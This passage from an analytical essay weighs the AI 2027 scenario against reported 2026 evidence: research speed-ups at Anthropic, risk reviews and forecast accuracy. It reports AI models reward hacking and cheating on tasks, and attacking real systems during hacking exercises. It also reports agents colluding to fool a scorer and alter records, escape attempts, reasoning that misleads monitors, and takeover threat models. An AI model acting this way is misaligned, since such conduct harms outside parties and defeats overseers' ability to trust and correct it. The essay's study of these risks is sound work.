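Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for why the estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to the benchmarks less than other developers do.

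Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely accepted METR's findings but came to doubt that AI caused so much of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in the help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did increase it, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Such an increase would still be partly due to AI. But a company can shift chips to experiments only until it runs short of them for other uses, so this speedup should not compound as the forecasts require.

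Tadepalli also finds the reported gains in labour hard to believe. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff rated how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speedup reached twelvefold in October, close to Cotra's estimate of tenfold. But on Tadepalli's assumptions, even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models.

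OpenAI asked its researchers about a trade of this kind. They estimated that the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to speeding up labour by a factor of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12 percent faster. The comparison probably understates AI's help, since GPT-5.2 was itself useful to researchers, but the resulting figure is still much lower than those from the polls.

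People's reports of their own productivity are generally weak evidence. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they remembered its earlier findings that people's sense of how much AI helped them differed from the measured effect.

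Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He thinks METR's results greatly strengthen the case for the first link, but strengthen the second less because a shortage of chips for experiments could still limit research. Anthropic's speed-up counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in chips. It leaves open a more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace.

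A cap at that level would rule out the later months of *AI 2027*, when the multiplier passes 50 and later reaches 2,000. The cap would not prevent the crossover, which comes when AI first surpasses the best human researchers. People would then face an AI that could deceive them about its research, but they would have much longer to discover the deception before the AI became superintelligent.

Tadepalli argues that the step from superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI could also be slow, because an AI might need data from outside AI research to become equally good at other work, and that data could take a long time to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings give little reason to expect this step to be quick. An AI that had not yet taken it might run a laboratory's research but be mediocre at politics or military command, so it would have to rely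 on people for longer.

### How much the models can do alone

Anthropic's figures for automation have risen steeply, but they measure different things. The simplest is the volume of code. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of that code, and the engineer directs and reviews the work.

Productivity rises less than the amount of code written. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure implied that coding agents made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

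A better measure here is who directs the work. Anthropic has published a graph showing how the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation has changed over time. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But companies tend to automate the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the tasks may take much longer to automate than the first.

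Bot Mutiny summarizes METR as reporting that, in October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". A company can apparently use AI to double its pace while still depending on people for the most important advances.

*AI 2027* describes a similar combination. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress while choosing experiments no better than a below-average OpenBrain scientist. So Anthropic could be on or ahead of the scenario's schedule despite the limits that METR found. The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on how good AI's research taste already is and how quickly it improves. Lifland and colleagues write that in the simulations behind the February date, AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Until AI has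 the taste of the best researchers, a company still needs its best scientists to direct the work, and they might notice when an AI's results don't make sense.

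## Would AIs at that level act against their developers without being caught?

A superhuman AI researcher would threaten its company only if it worked against the company and got away with it. In *AI 2027*, that takes four steps. First, training rewards the AI for looking good where nobody can tell whether it is good. Second, the AI develops stable aims that reach beyond its current task. Third, it hides those aims. Finally, the people in charge fail to notice, or notice and carry on. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 24 percent chance.

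Since the scenario came out, AI companies and outside investigators have documented models misbehaving in real computer systems as well as in tests. Their evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the second.

### Rewards for looking good

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic looked in the training of five Claude models for a habit related to reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it properly). An automated classifier flagged practice runs in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. These made up between 1.7 and 4.1 percent of runs, depending on the model and the stage of training. In the training of Claude Mythos 5, the most common argument was that the tests wouldn't check, which appeared in 42 percent of the flagged runs.

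This is the first step on a small scale. But as training went on, the rate fell for two of the models and stayed roughly flat for the other three, when it should have risen if training steadily rewarded the habit. Anthropic concludes that its training does not directly encourage the habit, though the count could have missed models that broke rules without writing about it.

Cheating rates vary widely between finished models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that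 had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating is not an inevitable result of training capable models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small cheats are a warning about behaviour when more is at stake. That seems reasonable for models that cheat often. But a low rate doesn't show that a model is safe, because an AI with long-term plans would have good reason not to cheat on a test of this kind.

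### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic's assessment is mainly about four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems. All four happened during hacking exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. They worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products.

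Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model first convinced itself that it was working on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

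In July, Anthropic had said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It revised this explanation for Mythos 5 after further experiments. When researchers reran the model with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

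The company found no coordination between copies in these four cases, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt at concealment. The models are much more like Agent-3, which uses bad means to do what people ask, than like Agent-4.

A separate case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, looks worse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported "a heap of deception" in the institute's findings, which also covered OpenAI's agents. The lack of concealment in the first four cases therefore doesn't hold for current models in general.

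### From cheating to lasting aims

The second step requires an AI to want something after the task is over. A supplement to AI 2027 on AI goals sets out several possibilities. The AI might adopt the goals in its written Spec, what its developers meant by those goals, or a distorted version of either. It might come to value high scores for their own sake, or things that usually helped it get high scores, such as information and resources. It might also have a mixture of goals, following the Spec in some situations and pursuing other aims in the rest.

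The story uses only one of these. Lifland told AXRP that its AIs come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. The team considered this outcome unlikely. The alternatives vary widely in how dangerous they are. An AI that follows the Spec is no threat to the people who wrote it. One that wants high scores has a motive to fool its graders, but it needs a further reason to take over the world, such as stopping anyone from ever lowering its scores.

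The incidents of 2026 fit an attachment to scores or to finishing the task better than they fit a general desire for power. They would be more serious if such an attachment spread into other behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, then gave it a simulated exercise that it could not complete honestly. The model attacked an outside company in 38 percent of runs, while eight other Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. Learning to cheat in training can thus lead a model to do much worse things elsewhere, though in this case the attack was still a way to complete the exercise.

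A company that automates its research runs thousands of agents together, and tests of one agent at a time may be poor evidence of how a group will behave. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of these agents, 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

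That last detail matters because the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4 is the least explained part of *AI 2027*. In the story, individual copies care little about themselves while the collective pursues a plan. The OpenAI agents showed that individual models can make sacrifices for a group without anyone deliberately training them to. Yet Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group was mainly trying to understand the test's scoring program in order to fool it or tamper with it. Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers.

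| | Anthropic's four incidents | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Agent-4 in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Finish the exercise | Fool the test's scorer | Gain power and shape its successor |
| Cooperation | None | About 1,200 agents | 300,000 copies |
| Concealment | None found | Tried to alter records of how they did the task | Hides its aims from everyone |
| Length | Up to 34 hours | Several days | Months |

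The OpenAI agents showed the cooperation that the scenario requires and some of the concealment, but they had no aim that would last beyond the test. Nobody has caught a real model pursuing such an aim over months, although current methods might well miss one that did.

### The case that alignment will keep pace

One good argument that developers will stay ahead of these problems is that the newest models behave better than those of a few months ago. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, while its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. In a related test on ordinary programming work, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

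Anthropic also has some idea of how to get such improvements. It builds training exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting this. Adding more of these and similar exercises halfway through Mythos 5's training lowered the average biased-reasoning score to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company thinks current methods can probably fix the specific failures in the four incidents.

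Developers have also sometimes acted on what they found. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, to improve safety. The committee makes a similar choice in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but at a later stage, when more is at risk.

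However, the evidence of better behaviour comes from tests whose reliability is doubtful. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better behaved or has just taught them to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. She knows of no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. In Anthropic's own comparison, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real system.

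Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company's first search of about 141,000 records missed one of the four incidents, so it then scanned about 481 million records to check that there were no others as serious. The investigation found the incidents because the models had not hidden the evidence.

Mythos 5 also shows how a careful company can make the wrong choice without any dramatic vote. Anthropic had trained one version with early forms of the exercises about impossible tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the range the company was used to, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders keep a suspect model because China is two months behind, whereas a preference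 for a more convenient product was enough to lead Anthropic to its choice.

### If people can still read the reasoning

In both endings of *AI 2027*, much depends on whether people can read what the models are thinking. The real cases support this emphasis, since investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI reconstructed what had happened largely from the models' written reasoning. However, while one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have caught the incident with the internal research model, this was probably only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it.

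The same kind of monitor would probably have failed with Mythos 5. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which persuaded the monitor that no real harm was taking place. The monitor flagged far more of the model's actions when Anthropic showed it the actions without the reasoning. Readable reasoning is therefore valuable evidence, but people can't take it at face value. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which suggests that what a model writes may depend on who it thinks is reading.

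Models' reasoning could become less useful to developers because models might stop reasoning in words that people understand, as with the neuralese of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz's alarm about OpenAI's Astra suggests that this may have begun. A company might then have only a model's behaviour to judge by, and an aligned AI and a patient adversary would both behave well on tests.

The reasoning might also stay readable but become less honest because training rewards thoughts that look good, as *AI 2027* warned. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its training had exposed models' reasoning to this kind of pressure, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which describes the extent as "quite a lot". Nobody knows how much damage this exposure did, but it means that a company that understands the danger may still fail to avoid it.

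If the first superhuman AI researchers reason in honest and readable English, they will find it much harder to act against their developers without being caught. They would have to plan a long deception without thinking about it in writing, and share the plan across thousands of copies. An AI that could keep its plans out of its written reasoning would not have this difficulty. Whether the AIs' reasoning is honest and readable may matter as much as a few months' difference in when they arrive, and developers have more control over it. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, lists readable reasoning among the things companies should be more willing to sacrifice some performance for.

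### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to mid-July, raised the rating to low.

Anthropic considers its models unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It thinks the known kinds of misalignment would do little harm, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. If it has missed such misalignment, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

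METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

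Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company has since promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

METR had relied on similar reasoning before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave limited capabilities as part of the reason for agreeing that the risk was very low. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) asked for more study of whether models recognise tests and whether they can reason in ways that people don't see. A year after the first review, capabilities had grown a great deal, but their limits were still the main part of the reasoning.

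This is the best available evidence on whether capability determines the crossover, and it supports the scenarios in one important respect. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do much harm, each more capable generation reduces the safety margin. Better alignment or better controls would have to make up for that loss, and METR did not find either good enough in July. That judgment may already be out of date for the far more powerful internal models that Axios has reported on.

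The review shows only that the company's evidence was not enough for outsiders to rule out that the models are misaligned. It also leaves open which capability matters. In *AI 2027* the decisive one is skill at AI research, but the risk that METR reviewed depends at least as much on whether a model can plan in secret, get past monitoring and act for a long time without help. A model could be very good at research and poor at those things. Sable, in the story by Yudkowsky and Soares, is good at them before it does any AI research. The scenarios' milestones are a reasonable guide to this risk only if research skill and these other abilities arrive at about the same time.

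### Takeover within a year

Paul Christiano thinks the remaining margin could disappear very soon. Speaking to Patel in November 2026, as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board, he said that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed.

Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI development, which could quickly increase the amount and quality of the work that goes into new models. He considers it urgent to find out whether the world is three, six or twelve months away from AI that could overthrow a government. At some point in such an intelligence explosion, people would probably lose control of the systems they were building. He also doubts that companies' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to reveal when things start to go wrong.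 This doubt is the fourth step in the argument, and the failure to anticipate Mythos 5's behaviour gives it some support.

According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with. This answers Tadepalli's objection that an AI might need a lot of data from outside AI research before it was dangerous in other areas. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the kind of event Christiano has in mind as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. A group of agents inside a company would gain effective control of it, copy themselves out, take over the internet's infrastructure, and then overthrow the government.

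Christiano expects alignment to keep pace for a while, because better graders and fewer opportunities to cheat should help with the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and his main hope is that AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* describes how that could fail if the AIs doing the work are already misaligned.

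His numbers fit together only roughly. He gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10 percent risk of takeover would mean that superintelligence leads to one about three times in ten, and his higher figure for full speed implies a larger share. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him in Toronto putting the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that misalignment would end people's normal lives within a year. That figure included harm to bystanders, so it covers more than a takeover. He compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if development follows the fastest and easiest path.

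Wilkins replies that Christiano's position on the board of a leading AI company undermines his warning, because someone who believed it would try to stop the work. That might be a fair criticism of Christiano's conduct, but it doesn't affect whether his forecast is right, and he is in fact asking the companies to stop improving their algorithms for now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he admits few people share this view.

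A more useful objection is that the recent evidence Christiano cited is about capability and doesn't make it more likely that a very capable AI would want to take over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Constantin reports that the recent evidence was hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month and METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. The prediction that an AI would want to take over therefore rests on older arguments and on incidents in which the models had much smaller aims.

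Others accept the danger but consider it less likely or expect it later. Mowshowitz calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity loses control over its future during 2027, and warns against plans that work only if everything happens that year. Jurkovic, who co-wrote METR's review, gives perhaps early 2028 as his median date for superintelligence if nobody slows development. He thinks that July's models posed little risk and that companies may need to pause within 6 to 12 months. These views are consistent because he thought the models were safe mainly because of what they could not yet do.

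## How well the forecasts have done and what the method can show

It is too early to score Christiano's warning about the coming year, but *AI 2027*'s authors have already checked part of their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with events and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They have since raised that estimate.

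### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each quantity predicted in *AI 2027* had changed, as a percentage of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave results between 58 and 66 percent. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75 percent, so the method they preferred made their scenario look worse.

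| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The result for METR's time horizon depends on which prediction it is compared with. The time horizon measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

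The scenario's takeoff lasts through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in chips and research staff to slow.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Part of this rise may come from a change of method, since the group had stopped counting its predictions about mid-2025 test scores, including the one it missed badly. It considered its account of early 2026, which described the automation of coding, very accurate. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In the scenario, China has by then merged its AI projects and given them priority for chips, but the group saw no sign of this. It also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the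 level of security it had predicted, because neither company was secure against its own AI agents.

The group's largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it chose as a measure. The forecasters doubted the survey because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's August update, a reader objected that the forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. The forecasters agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over the group's impressions. The error matters for the ending of *AI 2027*, in which a public outcry leads to the committee that votes on Agent-4.

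The predictions checked so far have done well, but this is weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. They are mostly about chips, money, test scores and the speed of research, whereas whether misalignment becomes the main danger depends on what goals an AI has in 2027 and whether anyone discovers them.

### Other forecasters

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

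AI progressed in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one on the list, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

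Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that covered only that year. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81 percent. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned.

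Kokotajlo's record also includes a 2021 scenario that Scott Alexander said in *Introducing AI 2027* could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". But two good scenarios are a small sample, and Kokotajlo became well known partly because the first did well.

*Situational Awareness* is harder to grade because most of its deadlines have not passed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a mid-2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the forecasts of AGI by 2027 and a government project by 2027 or 2028 as still undecided. It says Aschenbrenner was wrong to claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead, because two Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

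### How the authors' dates moved

The year a forecaster thinks most likely for an event can be much earlier than the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, gives each of the next three years 10 percent, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030.

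The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that the *Guardian* and other newspapers ran misleading headlines that compared the group's old most likely year with a newer median, which made the change look larger than it was. Some of the newspapers also implied that the group had once been confident about 2027.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland's median for the same |
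|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, while in the story OpenBrain has one in March 2027. During 2025 he moved his dates even later because of mistakes in the timelines model and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

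In early 2026 the forecasters moved their dates closer, after earlier pushing them back. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years of a person's work to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

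By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for top-expert-dominating AI was November 2028, according to a reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's charts in a comment on its update. That was close to his April 2025 median. While his median had moved earlier, his most likely year had moved later, from 2027 to 2028. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, the whole group came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

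Subtracting the median dates of two milestones also doesn't give the median time between them. Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that his medians for an automated coder and a top-expert-dominating AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Both dates have a long tail of late possibilities, and adding the tails together pushes the later median back.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked from the same evidence for years, but their forecasts have not converged. According to an explanation on the AI Futures Project's site, their largest difference outside the model is intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. When a reader pointed out in August that the gap was not closing, Lifland called this somewhat concerning.

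### Faults in the timelines model

The model published with *AI 2027* mainly extrapolated the growth in METR's time horizon. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate and another 45 percent that each doubling would take less time than the last. He now thinks the second is much more likely, because an AI that was better than people at long projects should succeed at tasks of any length.

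The forecast depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is assumed to be than the one before. Suppose the horizon's next doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time. Infinitely many doublings then take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in five years. If each doubling is only 1 percent shorter, that takes 50 years. A few years of data can hardly distinguish a 10 percent reduction from a 1 percent one.

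METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes this criticism of the newer AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Changing the one that controls how quickly doubling times shorten could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that AI research won't be almost fully automated until about 2032.

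Outsiders also found plain mistakes in the original model. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a critic who writes as titotal with finding several, and he corrected the model in response. He rejects titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. The corrections changed the dates more than the story, which could happen in much the same way several years later.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons, and it now prefers to start from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

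This method is also uncertain, but less so. The wait is about 13 months if the starting point is the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April, and about 33 months if it is a 1.2-fold speed-up, the upper figure from a METR study. The full model allows for faster growth as automation advances.

Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on programmers' speed, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is only modest support for the dates, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. One reader also doubted the revenue method, since a company can sell more AI without getting much closer to replacing its programmers. Less than three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic nevertheless surprised the group.

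### One path among many

A story with many steps is less likely than any one of its steps. Suppose a path to the crossover has five steps: AI automates coding by a certain date, research then speeds up greatly, the resulting AI has aims of its own, it hides them, and its developers keep using it. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). Adding a sixth step at 80 percent, such as a Chinese theft in a particular month, lowers that to about 26 percent.

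The 33 percent is the chance of that path alone, and there are other paths to the crossover. If there were a separate 10 percent chance that an AI escaped before it automated research, as Sable does, the total would be 43 percent. Nobody can list every path, so nobody can calculate the crossover's probability from a scenario or dismiss the crossover by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story.

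Writing out a scenario step by step can reveal that a step is missing. Lifland said on AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a hopeful ending that would still work if alignment needed more than a two- or three-month slowdown, but they could not make the necessary geopolitics realistic. Someone arguing for a slowdown in general terms could easily have missed this problem.

A detailed story is hard to revise. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved back to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, but the team changed little because delaying the story's events by a year would have taken a lot of work. Lifland thinks the title helped focus readers' attention on 2027. The team added the second ending partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than it was. But both endings share every event up to the committee's vote, so they cannot show what would happen if, say, automated research sped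 up progress much less.

The AI Futures Project offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote. Veld's variant and CFG's ten endings provide some alternatives. CFG's endings show more clearly which assumptions change the outcome, but each story has less room for the details that make *AI 2027* easy to check.

Another weakness is that a writer working alone decides how everyone will react. The team's tabletop exercises address this by having players take the parts of rival governments and companies, and the players may respond in ways the writer had not considered. But the organisers still have to decide what the AI can do and how quickly it improves, and critics dispute those assumptions. If 25 games start from the same assumptions, they do not provide 25 independent tests of them.

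### The premises of Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends its scenario, so it cannot be graded on whether governments follow it. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "the least bad plan we currently know of". Its premises are still open to criticism. Before it came out, Filan suggested to Lifland that the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* had involved wishful thinking about alignment, and that the new scenario would involve wishful thinking about governments. Lifland thought this was a good way to put it.

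A reader of the August update made a related complaint. The plan describes at length how the world would change once AI matched top experts, but the reader thought it more important to win over the politicians who would have to adopt the plan, or to get them out of office. This is a fair objection to the plan as a guide to action, but a weaker one if the plan is read as an account of what a sufficient agreement would have to contain.

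Plan A assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the group's November forecasts leave much less time to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections. Lifland and colleagues now say that ideally the whole industry would pause first and an international agreement would follow. Pausing first would save time, but competing companies would have to stop before any treaty bound them.

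China's willingness to accept limits and inspections is uncertain too. If its government does not yet give advanced AI the urgency that *AI 2027* supposed, it may see little reason to admit foreign inspectors, but it would also have less to give up by accepting limits.

### Which danger appeared first

*AI 2027* introduces both dangers in its account of late 2025. Agent-1 could help terrorists design a bioweapon. It also flatters researchers and hides its failures in a few staged tests. The bioweapons prediction was only about what a model could do, and the AI Futures Project judged it to be on track by February 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their ratings of how dangerous their models were in biology.

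The scenario predicted that AI in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents of misaligned behaviour as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In those years, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically under the name Sydney, and Google's Gemini told a user to die. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group lists this as a possible counterexample, though users had partly prompted it.

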